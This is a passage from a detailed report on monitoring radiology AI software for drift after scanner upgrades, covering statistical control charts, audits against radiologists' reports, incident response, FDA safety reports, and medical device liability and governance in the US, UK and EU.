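An upgrade then raises the flag rate on one of the ten scanners from 12% to 36%. The other nine stay at 12%, so the pooled rate is (9 × 12% + 36%) / 10 = 14.4%, which is usually too low to raise an alarm. A chart for the affected scanner alone has a wider limit, because the flag rate in 50 examinations varies more by chance, but it makes the fault much easier to see.

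| | One pooled chart | Ten separate charts |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations a week | 500 | 50 on each |
| Upper limit | 16.4% | 25.8% |
| Expected flag rate after the fault | 14.4% | 36% on the affected scanner |
| Chance of detecting the fault in a given week | 11% | 95% |
| False alarms a year | About 0.1 | About 2.7 |

The pooled chart would take about nine weeks on average to raise an alarm, by which time the faulty scanner would have imaged about 450 patients. The scanner's own chart would usually raise an alarm after the first week, when 50 patients had been imaged. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) notes that systems for detecting drift nevertheless typically pool data centrally, and proposes a separate monitor for each site.

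Separate charts produce more false alarms. In theory, a figure exceeds a three-standard-deviation limit by chance about once in 740 weeks. With only 50 examinations and a 12% baseline, this happens about once in 200 weeks. A hospital with ten such tools on ten scanners would have 100 charts and about 27 false alarms a year, or one every two weeks. Staff who investigate that many false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously.

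One remedy is to act only when the same chart exceeds its limit two weeks in a row. The 100 charts would then produce a false alarm about once in seven years, and the hospital would still have a 90% chance of detecting the tripled flag rate within two weeks. Some faults are too dangerous to leave for an extra week, so the rule should not apply to every tool.

The weekly chart for a single scanner also cannot detect a fall in the flag rate, because its lower limit would be below zero and even a week without flags would raise no alarm. A fall can be worse than a rise because it may mean that the software is missing disease, as it did on the Philips device in Switzerland. Combining four weeks gives 200 examinations and a lower limit of 5.1%. If the flag rate has fallen to 4%, the four-week chart will raise an alarm about four times out of five.

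Luis and colleagues used a cumulative sum chart, which is better at detecting small, lasting shifts. For a 12% baseline flag rate and a test for doubled odds, the chart adds 0.58 to a running total for each flagged examination and subtracts 0.11 for each unflagged one. The total stays near zero, its minimum, while the flag rate is normal and climbs if the rate rises. The team also adjusted the expected rate for each patient's age and sex, so that a week with many older patients would not look like a fault.

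Four findings crossed a limit, three for one AI product and one for the other. But the team used a separate chart for each finding, product and direction of change. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the team did not correct for the number of charts. Eighty such charts would produce four false alarms on average.

### Agreement with radiologists' reports

Radiologists already write reports for most examinations, so hospitals can compare AI results with these reports without making extra diagnoses. The Royal College of Radiologists describes two ways to do this for pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays. In the simple audit, staff review every X-ray the software flagged during a set period, which measures false alarms but cannot find missed cases. In the fuller version, a text search finds reports that mention pneumothorax, excluding phrases such as "no pneumothorax",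 and a radiologist reviews each case where the software and report disagree. The college says hospitals can skip this review when they only want to detect a trend, provided they always use the same method.

The American College of Radiology offers an automated version, a registry called Assess-AI. Each hospital submits AI results, report text, patient demographics and data about the examination. A large language model reads each report and answers a question such as whether the radiologist reported bleeding in the skull. The *Assess-AI FAQs* call the answer "surrogate ground truth" because the model inferred it and can make mistakes. The registry calculates how often the AI result and the report agree, and compares the hospital with national figures and similar hospitals.

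The fee ranges from $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the number of imaging sites and radiologists, and new participants pay another $500 to register. The American College of Radiology (2026) names 12 uses that the registry supports, including brain haemorrhage, blood clots in the lung and fractures of the neck. The list does not include lung nodules or breast cancer, so a hospital may have to make its own comparison for tools that look for those conditions.

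The software's overall rate of agreement with radiology reports can stay high even when it fails completely. Suppose 200 of 10,000 head CTs show haemorrhage, and the software finds 180 of those and wrongly flags 294 of the others. It disagrees with the reports in 314 cases, so agreement is 96.9%. If a fault then makes it return "negative" for every scan, it disagrees only on the 200 haemorrhages, and agreement rises to 98%. The hospital therefore has to separately track the share of reported haemorrhages that the software flagged and the share of its flags that the reports confirm.

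Agreement can also rise because radiologists start to follow the software. Luis and colleagues asked four readers at each of two trusts to accept or reject AI results in ten sessions over three months. Agreement did not increase at one trust, but rose from about 70% to about 83% at the other, according to their statistical model. Without the correct diagnoses, the researchers could not tell whether the readers had learned when to rely on the software or had become less critical of it.

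A radiologist's report is an independent check on the software only if the radiologist wrote it without seeing the AI result, because a wrong result can mislead them. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which deliberately biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. A department can arrange for radiologists to report a small random sample of scans each month without seeing the AI result.

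Confirmed outcomes, such as biopsy results, avoid this problem. They are useful for an annual review of each tool but come too late to protect patients from a bad upgrade.

### Detecting a change and finding its cause

Soliman argues that hospitals should check the pixels as well as monitor outputs and headers, because outputs and headers alone can show that performance has changed but not whether image acquisition caused it.

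Despite this objection, comparing the software's results with radiology reports is still worthwhile, because the reports already exist and staff don't have to guess in advance what might go wrong. A test of image noise and sharpness would detect a new reconstruction filter, but it would miss a wrong threshold or a batch of results attached to the wrong patients. Both of those errors would increase disagreement between the results and the reports. Assess-AI also records imaging equipment, protocols and software versions, so staff can check whether the disagreements come from one scanner or one version. In Grampian, the image header was enough to identify the upgrade. Pixel measurements are most useful when the headers show no difference, and a hospital with little money should add them last.

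### Deciding when to act

In an example from the Royal College, the disagreement rate for pneumothorax rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits. The department then reviews the affected cases and watches all pneumothorax detections more closely until it understands the cause. The college also lists temporary suspension as a possible response to rising disagreement.

Whether a disagreement rate of 8% is alarming depends on the size of the audit. In a sample of 50 X-rays, 8% is four disagreements, and a tool whose underlying rate is still 3% would produce four or more about 6% of the time. In a sample of 100, the same tool would produce eight or more disagreements about 1% of the time. An audit of 50 is therefore too small for this trigger, particularly in a department that audits many tools.

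A single result attached to the wrong patient is enough to suspend a tool without a second audit, because other patients may be affected. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* advises departments to decide in advance which events require a formal reassessment or suspension. The Royal College recommends that one named person be responsible for monitoring and report regularly to the clinical director. Geis suggests that PACS administrators do the daily work, because they already install, monitor and roll back imaging systems, although they would need new skills.

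### Responding to a failure

The first step is to stop the faulty results from reaching clinicians. If only one scanner is affected, staff can hide the results from that scanner and keep the tool running on the others. If they do not yet know how far the fault extends, they should suspend the whole tool. Either way, the worklist has to show that the software is off.

Next, staff save the logs, image headers, AI results and version numbers before anyone restarts or repairs the system. Luis and colleagues could not analyse the inputs and AI results from one of their two trusts because the platform had deleted the raw data after 30 days. A hospital that audits every three months needs to keep such data much longer.

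Staff then list the patients whose results may be wrong. The list should start from the last date the system is known to have worked, because the fault began before the alarm. Radiologists should first re-read the examinations in which the AI result could have affected the patient's care, such as those that only one person read because the software gave them a low score. If false positives rose, the hospital should also look for patients who had unnecessary follow-up tests.

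The pattern of the failure often shows where on the image path to look for the cause.

| Pattern | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| One tool stops returning results | Routing rule, series names, AI server |
| One scanner's flag rate changes | That scanner's software, protocol and dose |
| Every scanner's flag rate changes on the same day | AI version, threshold, AI server |
| The server produces results but clinicians do not see them | Return route, archive, viewer |
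| Flag rate and reported disease rise together | The mix of patients |

Staff can narrow the search further by rerunning the stored benchmark examinations. If the scores match the earlier ones, the model and its server are probably working as before, and the cause is more likely to be the new images or the way they reached the software. If the scores differ, staff should check the AI version, the model files and the software libraries on the server.

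The hospital should inform every supplier on the affected part of the path. Useful details include software versions, device identifiers and error logs. Other hospitals with the same combination also need to know, and NHS trusts can use the Royal College's registry to look for them.

British departments should also record the incident in the hospital's own system and report it to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) through its Yellow Card scheme, whether or not the vendor does. The college's definition of an incident includes events that almost caused an injury and those that affected a diagnosis or treatment. Legal duties to report differ between countries.

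The tool has to pass the test that would have exposed the fault before it returns to use, and staff should add that test to the permanent set. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose a similar scheme that assigns each kind of failure a responsible person, a limit and a response such as restriction or rollback. They caution that there is little evidence that such governance reduces harm to patients.

### What safety reports to the FDA show

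The FDA publishes reports of device problems in its MAUDE database. Faults between systems should appear there if they are common and well reported. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports, submitted between 2015 and October 2021, about devices that use machine learning. The analysis attributed 82% of the reports to problems with input data rather than errors by the algorithm, and 16% of the reports described actual harm.

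That figure mostly reflects broken machinery, so it does little to show that the software's surroundings matter more than the software itself. Of the 218 input problems, 203 involved a device that captured no data, often because of a mechanical failure such as a jammed or broken moving part. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. Only 15 reports described flawed data that reached the algorithm, compared with 25 that described errors by the algorithm itself. One report concerned CT scans that would not import into a radiotherapy planning system, and only one involved computer-assisted detection software. The analysis therefore provides very little evidence about AI software that receives images through a hospital network.

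Its findings on users are more informative. Of the 18 reports about mistakes in using a device, 10 described harm, compared with 33 of the 248 reports about device problems. The numbers are small, and people may be more likely to report a mistake that hurt someone.

More recent counts have similar gaps. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reports, including 30 injuries and one death, but they concerned only 36 of 691 devices. The other 655 may be safe, little used or faulty in ways that nobody noticed. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted reports into 27 categories of device problem. The software category includes both AI systems and ordinary programs, so it does not separate a model's error from a programming fault.

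These reports cannot provide a failure rate because nobody knows how many examinations the devices processed. Sebin and Karaman Sebin add that the reports rarely separate the AI from the hardware, the data transfer, the workflow and the user. Manufacturers submitted 241 of the 266 reports in the earlier analysis, and hospitals and other facilities submitted 11. A manufacturer usually sees only its own product, while a hospital sees more of the path but can report a silent failure only after its own monitoring has found one.

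## Who is legally responsible for an untested combination

Medical device law in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union mostly regulates one product at a time. Each manufacturer is responsible for its own device and the hospital is responsible for its patients' care, but nobody has to get approval for the particular combination of scanner, router and AI software that a hospital connects for its own use.

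Suppose company A, which makes CT scanners, upgrades the software on a hospital's scanner during a service visit. The upgrade changes how the scanner reconstructs images, and nobody tells the hospital. Company B's AI software, which looks for lung nodules, then gives a patient's early cancer a score below the threshold. The radiologist overlooks it too. A later scan finds the cancer when it is harder to treat.

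| Party | What it knew | What it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Company A (scanner) | The upgrade changes the images | Which AI software analyses them |
| Company B (AI software) | Its model is sensitive to reconstruction | That A had upgraded this scanner |
| Company C (AI platform) | The headers show a new scanner software version | Whether the new version matters |
| Hospital | It uses both products | That the images had changed |

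### United States

The FDA clears most imaging AI through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. Clearance covers the product for its stated use, but does not establish that the software works on every scanner a customer owns or will still work after someone upgrades one.

A needs a new clearance if a change could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of its scanner. A would probably judge this by whether radiologists can still read the images. In Grampian, human readers did as well after the mammography upgrade as before it, while the AI's flag rate nearly tripled. A could therefore reasonably conclude that its upgrade needs no new clearance, yet the upgrade could still cause B's software to fail.

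The FDA's 2017 guidance on interoperable devices is more relevant to this problem. It recommends that manufacturers test the interfaces through which their products exchange data and tell users which products and versions a device is meant to connect to. But these recommendations are not legally binding, and they focus on the interface. In this case the interface worked, because the image arrived intact with a correct header.

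B would still struggle to argue that the failure was unforeseeable. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy on medical device regulation, points to another FDA guidance document, on radiological imaging, which lists reconstruction algorithms and different software versions among the sources of error.

B may also have a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes to its product and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the changes, the manufacturer can make them without a new application each time. When the FDA proposed the idea in 2019, its examples included extending an algorithm to data from another manufacturer's CT scanners. According to the Johner Institute, the FDA created a device class in June 2026 for machine-learning software that measures or outlines structures in radiological images and comes with such a plan. Makers of similar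 products can cite the class when they apply for clearance.

B's plan might allow it to set a new threshold for each new release of scanner software, if the software passes a specified test. That would speed up the repair, but B first has to find out about the upgrade. The plan covers only B's changes to its own product, so it doesn't authorise A's upgrade or require A to announce it.

In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift. The request set no requirements. It is unclear what the FDA has done with the comments, so a hospital should not assume that they led to a new federal monitoring duty.

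A hospital that learns of a death or serious injury has 10 working days to report it. Deaths go to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries go to the manufacturer. Manufacturers usually have 30 days to report to the FDA. A hospital does not have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, so it could find and fix a sudden change in the flag rate without telling the FDA.

The patient would usually claim compensation under state law. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed such claims against the maker of a device with 510(k) clearance. It is less clear whether a manufacturer must warn about a danger that arises only with someone else's product. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the Supreme Court recognised a duty to warn under three conditions:

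- the product requires another part in order to work;
- the manufacturer knows, or has reason to know, that the combination is likely to be dangerous;
- the manufacturer has no reason to believe that users will realise this.

That reasoning fits B better than A, because B's software needs a scanner but A's scanner works without AI. However, the case concerned asbestos on ships, and the ruling covers only maritime law. State courts take different approaches, and it is unsettled whether software counts as a product.

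The claim against the hospital would depend on what a reasonably careful hospital would have done. The patient's lawyers could cite the American College of Radiology's practice parameter for imaging AI, although the college does not intend its parameters to set a legal standard.

### United Kingdom

In Great Britain, *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* require manufacturers to collect and review experience with their devices in use. The regulations came into force on 16 June 2025, the date given in BSI's *Great Britain’s Updated Post-Market Surveillance Requirements Now in Force*. That was six months after the government made them, on 16 December 2024 according to the UK Parliament. The Royal College of Radiologists gives their starting date as 1 October 2024, but that is when the separate radiation regulations, which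 require the AI inventory, took effect. Northern Ireland still follows the EU's device rules, as Taylor Wessing's *Updated post-market surveillance rules for medical devices in the UK* explains.

The regulations apply only to devices that manufacturers put on the market or into service from that date on. If the hospital installed B's software in 2023 and updated it in 2026, lawyers could disagree about whether the update is a new device. The same question arises for new software on A's old scanner.

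If the regulations apply, the missed cancer probably counts as an incident. The definition includes a diagnostic device's erroneous result that informs a treatment decision, even if the device has not malfunctioned. B could argue that an unflagged scan informed no decision, but the lack of a flag may well have contributed to the decision not to investigate further. The definition also includes inadequate information from the manufacturer.

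A manufacturer must report any serious incident involving its device, meaning one that led, or might have led, to death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. It has 15 days from becoming aware of the incident, or 10 if someone died or got seriously and unexpectedly worse. A's scanner produced the images, so A may have to report as well as B.

The regulations do much less to make A share information with B beforehand. Each manufacturer has to look for "any impact on the post-market surveillance of other devices". This wording is vague, and it concerns the monitoring of those devices, not their performance. Each manufacturer also needs a process for communicating with the regulator, the body that certified the device, users and suppliers, but the list does not include the makers of other equipment that the hospital connects to the device. A therefore needs a way to communicate with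 the hospital, but has no explicit duty to tell B anything.

England also has two paired standards for health IT. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that a manufacturer must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. A hospital must assess and manage the risks of installing and using the system. In this case, B should have recorded changes in scanner software as a hazard and told the hospital how to control it. The hospital should have included the hazard in its own assessment and arranged to be told about upgrades.

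Official sources disagree about how binding these standards are. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* calls compliance "legally required". *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) also presents DCB0129 as mandatory. But NHS England says that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. A body with that duty must consider the standard seriously and have a good reason to depart from it, but it does not have to follow every requirement.

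Parliament has since strengthened the law so that new standards of this kind can bind health bodies (from 7 July 2025) and IT suppliers (from 5 February 2026). NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the two standards. According to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*, the consultation on the revision closed on 11 September 2026. NHS England had already held 11 focus groups, which named AI governance and complex interactions between systems among the gaps in the current standards.

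The patient would most likely sue the NHS trust for negligence. The patient would not have to prove carelessness if they sued A or B under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable for defective products. But it is uncertain whether downloaded diagnostic software counts as a product under the Act, which Parliament passed long before hospitals used such software.

### European Union

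Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, if a manufacturer intends its device for use with other equipment, the whole combination must be safe and must not impair the devices' specified performance. The manufacturer must state any restrictions on the label or in the instructions for use. It must also reduce the risk of harmful interactions between software and its IT environment.

These rules clearly apply to B, whose software is useless without a scanner, but less clearly to A, which may never have intended its scanner for use with B's product. It is also unsettled how far B is responsible for scanner software that did not exist when B tested its own.

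A company that sells several devices together as a system must check that they are compatible. This duty does not cover a hospital that connects devices for its own patients, but national law may regulate such a hospital. Germany's ordinance on operating medical devices, for example, allows hospitals to run connected devices only if they are suitable for that combination. After an upgrade, a German hospital would need some reason to believe that the combination is still suitable.

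The AI Act will add duties for hospitals as "deployers", the Act's term for organisations that use AI systems. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that most AI-enabled devices will count as high-risk and will have to comply with both the Act and the device rules. A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

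Deployers must also ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as they control those data. A hospital chooses which scanner feeds the software, but it doesn't control how A calculates an image. Nobody yet knows how courts will apply this duty to an upgrade the hospital never heard about.

The hospital must keep the system's logs for at least six months. That is too short for this case, because a missed cancer may take a year or more to appear.

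These deployer duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them by a year.

| Date | What changes | Effect on a case like this |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | Deadline for countries to adopt new product liability rules | Software counts as a product if it goes on the market after this date |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act's high-risk duties start for medical devices | Hospital must monitor B's software and check the inputs it controls |
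| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk AI intended for public authorities | Older AI software in public hospitals may have to comply |

AI software already on the market before August 2028 stays outside the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* adds that the exemption covers a whole type and model, so B could keep selling new copies of an unchanged product. A's upgrade changes the scanner, not the design of B's software, so it presumably would not end the exemption. The 2030 deadline limits the exemption for systems intended for public authorities, but it is not clear that every public hospital counts as a public authority.

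The timetable could change again. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to make the device rules the main framework for medical AI and apply the AI Act only in limited ways. The Council of the European Union reported that the European Parliament aimed to vote on its position in early 2027, but Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the vote would be in December. As of early December 2026, the proposal is not law.

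The new Product Liability Directive may matter more to the patient. A court deciding whether a product is defective has to consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people will use with it. B could therefore be liable if it should have expected scanner upgrades and did nothing to protect patients from them. The patient could also argue that A should have expected customers to analyse its images with AI. The directive does not cover products that went on the market before 9 December 2026, so most equipment now in hospitals remains under the 1985 rules, which do not mention software.

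### The network standard IEC 80001-1

The international standard IEC 80001-1 addresses this problem more directly than device law does. It covers risk management for IT networks that contain medical devices, and it gives the central role to the hospital rather than a manufacturer. The first edition, from 2010, requires the organisation that runs the network to appoint a risk manager, assess changes before they go live and keep the network under review. It also provides for responsibility agreements, in which the hospital, device manufacturers and IT suppliers set out each party's tasks and the information it must share. The current edition dates from 2021.

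If the hospital had followed the standard, a written agreement would have required A to describe the upgrade in advance. The risk manager would have identified B's software as a product that depends on the scanner. The hospital could then have hidden the AI results until it had tested the software on new images.

International standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them. The AI and Digital Regulations Service recommends IEC 80001-1 to NHS organisations as support for introducing connected devices safely. A hospital can make the responsibility agreement binding by including it in its purchase contracts. This is much easier before it buys a scanner, because the supplier gains little from accepting new obligations once the hospital has paid.

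Even without a contract, a patient's lawyer could use the standard as evidence of what a careful hospital does. That argument would be weaker if few hospitals followed the standard.

### The platform supplier

C's legal role depends on what its platform does. Software that only transfers or stores images is generally not a medical device under US law, and the EU's official guidance is similar. If C's platform also resizes images, changes their brightness or interprets results, C may be a device manufacturer with its own duties. If C sells B's software to hospitals, it may also be a distributor under EU law and have to check, among other things, that the product carries a CE mark and comes with instructions.

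C forwarded the images unchanged. Its server received the new software version in every header, so C could have detected the upgrade on the first day. However, none of the three jurisdictions has a general rule that requires a company that only forwards images to look for such changes, so any such duty has to come from the contract. If the contract includes an alert for new scanner software and C fails to send it, the hospital has a straightforward claim. Otherwise, C can argue that it did everything the hospital paid for.

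The AI Act will require a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies tools, services or components for it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act so that breaches of this duty can lead to fines. If B builds C's platform into its product, they will need such an agreement. It is less clear whether they will need one if the hospital buys the two products separately and connects them itself.

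### Contracts and disclaimers

A contract between a hospital and a supplier can divide the cost of a claim between them, but it usually cannot take away the patient's rights. In the United Kingdom, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury that its negligence causes. The EU's new directive bars contract terms that limit a manufacturer's liability towards the injured person.

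The hospital has much less protection than the patient. Suppose an English court awards the patient £1 million and attributes 50% of the responsibility to company B, 20% to company A and 30% to the hospital. The patient can collect the whole sum from the hospital, which would normally recover £700,000 from the two companies. But if B's contract caps its liability to the hospital at one year's fees of £40,000, and A's contract excludes all claims related to other companies' software, the hospital recovers only £40,000 and bears £960,000 instead of £300,000. A court may refuse to enforce an unreasonable clause in a supplier's standard terms, but the hospital would have to go to court to find out.

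If B's instructions for use state that it tested its product only with release 6 of A's software, a hospital that knowingly keeps using it with release 7 takes on much of the responsibility. The disclaimer protects B less if nobody told the hospital about the new release, although the hospital may have to explain why it had no way of finding out.

A general statement that customers must check the software on their own equipment helps B less, particularly if B's sales material promises compatibility with every CT scanner. Such a statement does not remove B's duties under device law, and a court may ask whether B gave customers enough information to do the check.

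### When the hospital changes the threshold itself

Suppose the hospital discovers the problem and lowers the threshold from 0.50 to 0.35 to restore the old flag rate. If B provides this setting and the instructions allow any value between 0.30 and 0.60, the hospital is using the product as B intended, but it remains responsible for choosing the value carefully. If the instructions fix the threshold at 0.50, the hospital may have modified the device.

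In the United States, the FDA treats anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance or safety specifications as a remanufacturer, with duties like those of the original manufacturer. Doctors, however, may generally use a cleared device in ways its label does not mention. It is unsettled whether a hospital that alters a threshold for its own patients is remanufacturing the device or practising medicine.

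The British surveillance regulations count a malfunction as an incident only if it occurs while someone is using the device according to its instructions. An erroneous diagnostic result that informs treatment counts even if the user did not follow the instructions. B may therefore have to report a cancer missed at a threshold the hospital chose, while arguing in court that the hospital caused the error.

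In the EU, a person who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system will also become its legal provider. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment and either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Moving a threshold could meet this definition, because it changes how many diseased patients the software misses. The original provider would still have to cooperate and supply information, and the 2026 amendment introduced fines for failing to do so.

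The hospital could also leave B's software unchanged and have C's platform apply a different threshold to B's scores. The effect on patients is the same, but the law is even less clear, because the hospital or C may have created a new device. It is safer to ask B to change the threshold, or at least to approve the new value in writing. In Grampian, the vendor in effect did this when it recalculated the thresholds.

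### Proving what caused the missed cancer

A patient who shows that someone breached a duty can still lose the claim if the breach made no difference to the outcome. A and B will point out that the radiologist read the scan and could have found the nodule. They may also argue that B's software would have missed it even before the upgrade, since no detector finds every cancer.

The best evidence would be a second reconstruction of the same raw data with the old scanner software. If the nodule scores 0.62 on that image and 0.31 on the original, the upgrade probably caused the AI software's miss. But the scanner will probably have deleted the raw data long before the cancer appears. The parties would then have to rely on tests of other patients' scans, which can show that the AI software became less sensitive but not that it would have flagged this nodule without the upgrade.

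The new EU directive makes it easier for patients to prove a claim. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the patient has shown that this is likely. The company can still rebut the presumption. In negligence claims in Britain and the United States, the patient generally has to prove that negligence caused the harm, and the hospital's records of scanner version, AI version, threshold and score may be the only evidence left.

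## Ways to govern combinations that nobody has evaluated

One way to close the gap that device law leaves between separately approved products is for regulators to assess the whole system in which medical AI works, not only the product. In *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020) argued that regulators such as the FDA should do this.

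### The argument for regulating systems

Gerke and colleagues argue that a vendor's test of software predicts results in practice less well than a drug trial does, because the software's benefit depends heavily on a hospital's staffing, training, workflow and data quality. They give the example of computer-aided detection, older software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. US public health insurance encouraged its use through payments in the early 2000s, but a later study found that radiologists did no better with it, and in some ways did worse.

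Even an improvement to a product can make care worse. In an example from an FDA discussion paper, software warns doctors that a patient is about to become unstable, and a new version gives the warning 15 minutes earlier with no more false alarms. But doctors who check the patient and see nothing wrong during the extra 15 minutes may begin to ignore the warnings. Insurers can also affect how doctors use a tool. A regulator may approve a tool because doctors can overrule it, but doctors will rarely do so if the insurer pays only for what the tool recommends.

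The algorithm's surroundings also change while the algorithm stays the same, so a single approval goes out of date. Under a full system approach, the regulator might approve software for one hospital and its trained users after looking at staffing, workflow, insurers' rules and local liability law. It would then review the approval as these changed. The closest precedent Gerke and colleagues offer is the British fertility regulator. It licenses individual clinics for mitochondrial replacement, which prevents a mother from passing on certain inherited diseases, and then approves each patient separately.

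Gerke and colleagues write mostly about people and institutions, and little about equipment. They suggest that more autonomous software may behave more predictably because fewer human reactions are involved. In the mammography studies from St. Gallen and Grampian, however, the software's scores changed with the machine that took the images, even though the scores were analysed without any human response to them. Gerke and colleagues also suggest that a regulator could approve an update to fully autonomous software by retesting it on a reference set of patients. That works for a new AI version but not for new scanner software, because stored images cannot test it. The case for looking at the whole system is therefore stronger for imaging than the one they made.

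### Why a regulator cannot approve every hospital

Gerke and colleagues concede that full system approval is not feasible, because it would need too much expertise, money and political support, and because regulators cannot control how people behave. It might also require new legislation and discourage innovation.

If a country has 500 hospitals, each running ten AI tools that are updated twice a year, reviewing every update at every hospital means 10,000 reviews a year. At two working days per review, this would take about 90 inspectors, which a large country could afford. But in two days an inspector can read documents and interview staff, not measure how many cancers the software misses on each scanner. This rough estimate also leaves out scanner upgrades.

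Gerke and colleagues therefore propose smaller steps. Regulators could require vendors to study how doctors and nurses respond to the software, train users, monitor use and run trials in the settings where hospitals will use the product. The FDA already required a training programme on how to take good images when it authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease. They also suggest that hospitals think of AI as a new hire. A good exam result does not show how a new doctor will work in a particular team, and hospitals keep assessing staff after hiring them.

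### Five arrangements and two test cases

At least five arrangements that go further than approving products alone, but stop short of inspecting every hospital, could cover untested combinations. Two cases help to compare them. On the Philips device in St. Gallen, the software missed almost a quarter of the cancers even with a threshold set for that device. In Grampian, De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) found, using stored images, that a mammography upgrade nearly tripled the flag rate (*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*). The comparison treats the Grampian case as if the service had been using the software on patients and nobody had told the people in charge of the software about the upgrade.

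| Arrangement | Who does most of the work | Philips device in St. Gallen | Upgrade in Grampian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only on listed configurations | Vendors | Catches it if the list requires results for each device | Catches it if the list names scanner software versions |
| Input checks built in by vendors | Vendors | Misses it unless the vendor blocks untested devices | Catches it at the first image if the check reads the version |
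| Compulsory local testing | Hospitals | Catches the shifted scores, probably not the lower sensitivity | Misses it unless someone repeats the test |
| Accreditation of facilities | Hospitals and reviewers | Catches it if reviewers ask for results by device | Catches it only through the hospital's own monitoring |
| Shared registry, sorted by configuration | Hospitals and the registry | Catches both problems if enough sites use the device | Misses it at the first site, then warns the others |

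### Listed configurations

A regulator could keep a list of configurations for which the vendor has published results, and allow hospitals to use AI software only on those. The list's usefulness would depend on the evidence vendors must provide before a device is added. The licence for the software in St. Gallen covered every mammography device, so a list copied from vendors' compatibility statements would have included the Philips device.

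A list based on measured performance would be long. The audit by Mackenzie and colleagues covered seven models of mammography machine, each with two to seven software versions, which makes between 14 and 49 combinations. With 8,550 examinations per combination, enough to estimate sensitivity to within 10 percentage points, the whole list would need between 120,000 and 419,000 examinations, not counting differences in processing settings. The study of Kheiron's Mia across four makes of device used 275,900 examinations, so testing on this scale is possible, but few small vendors could do it.

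A less demanding rule would require full accuracy results for each model but only a stable flag rate for each software version. Testing seven models on 8,550 examinations each and 49 versions on 267 each would take about 73,000 examinations. This rule would have exposed the upgrade in Grampian, but it would miss an upgrade that made the software worse at recognising cancer without changing how often it flagged women.

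Any list also creates a circular problem when new scanner software comes out. The AI vendor cannot test its product with a new release until some hospital runs that release, but the hospital cannot use the AI until the vendor has finished testing. The rule would have to let the AI run on the new images with its results hidden from clinicians, as in a silent trial.

### Input checks built in by the vendor

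The vendor knows best which devices supplied its training and test images. In St. Gallen, a check on the manufacturer field in the image header could have blocked Philips images or shown a warning with each score. A vendor has little reason to add such a check voluntarily, because it loses sales by excluding devices. Blum and colleagues ask vendors to disclose the devices and patient groups in their training data, which would help buyers but would not stop the software from scoring images from other devices.

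A check on the scanner's software version would have caught the Grampian upgrade from the first image. But most upgrades are probably harmless, and the AI software would refuse images after those too. If each scanner gets one upgrade a year and the vendor takes four weeks to clear it, every scanner goes without AI for about 8% of the year. For a tool that only reorders a reading list, it may be better to warn the hospital and keep refusal for software that has replaced a human reader.

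The FDA could require lists and input checks more easily than the other arrangements, because both concern the product and its labelling. It has less room to order hospitals to test or monitor, because its position is that it does not regulate the practice of medicine.

### Compulsory local testing

De Vries and colleagues recommend validating the software and its threshold in each new clinical setting before deployment, and Blum and colleagues also want tests on local data. In St. Gallen, such a test would soon have revealed the low flag rate on the Philips device, but not the lower sensitivity that remained after recalibration.

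A rule on local testing has to require results for each device. Otherwise, a programme could comply by testing all its devices together and reporting an overall sensitivity of 83.8%. The rule also has to specify which events require a new test. In Grampian, the upgrades invalidated a threshold that the vendor had set on local images, and Kelly and colleagues had to adjust thresholds that they had set on old images.

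Local testing also puts most of the work on the hospital, which knows less about the upgrade than the scanner manufacturer does and less about the model than the AI vendor does.

### A registry sorted by configuration

Hospitals could instead send their results to a shared registry that groups them by scanner model, scanner software and AI version. Of the five approaches, only this one could have measured the Philips problem properly. Screening in St. Gallen found 33 cancers on that device in two years. Ten programmes of the same size would take less than four months to find the 49 cancers needed for an estimate to within 10 percentage points.

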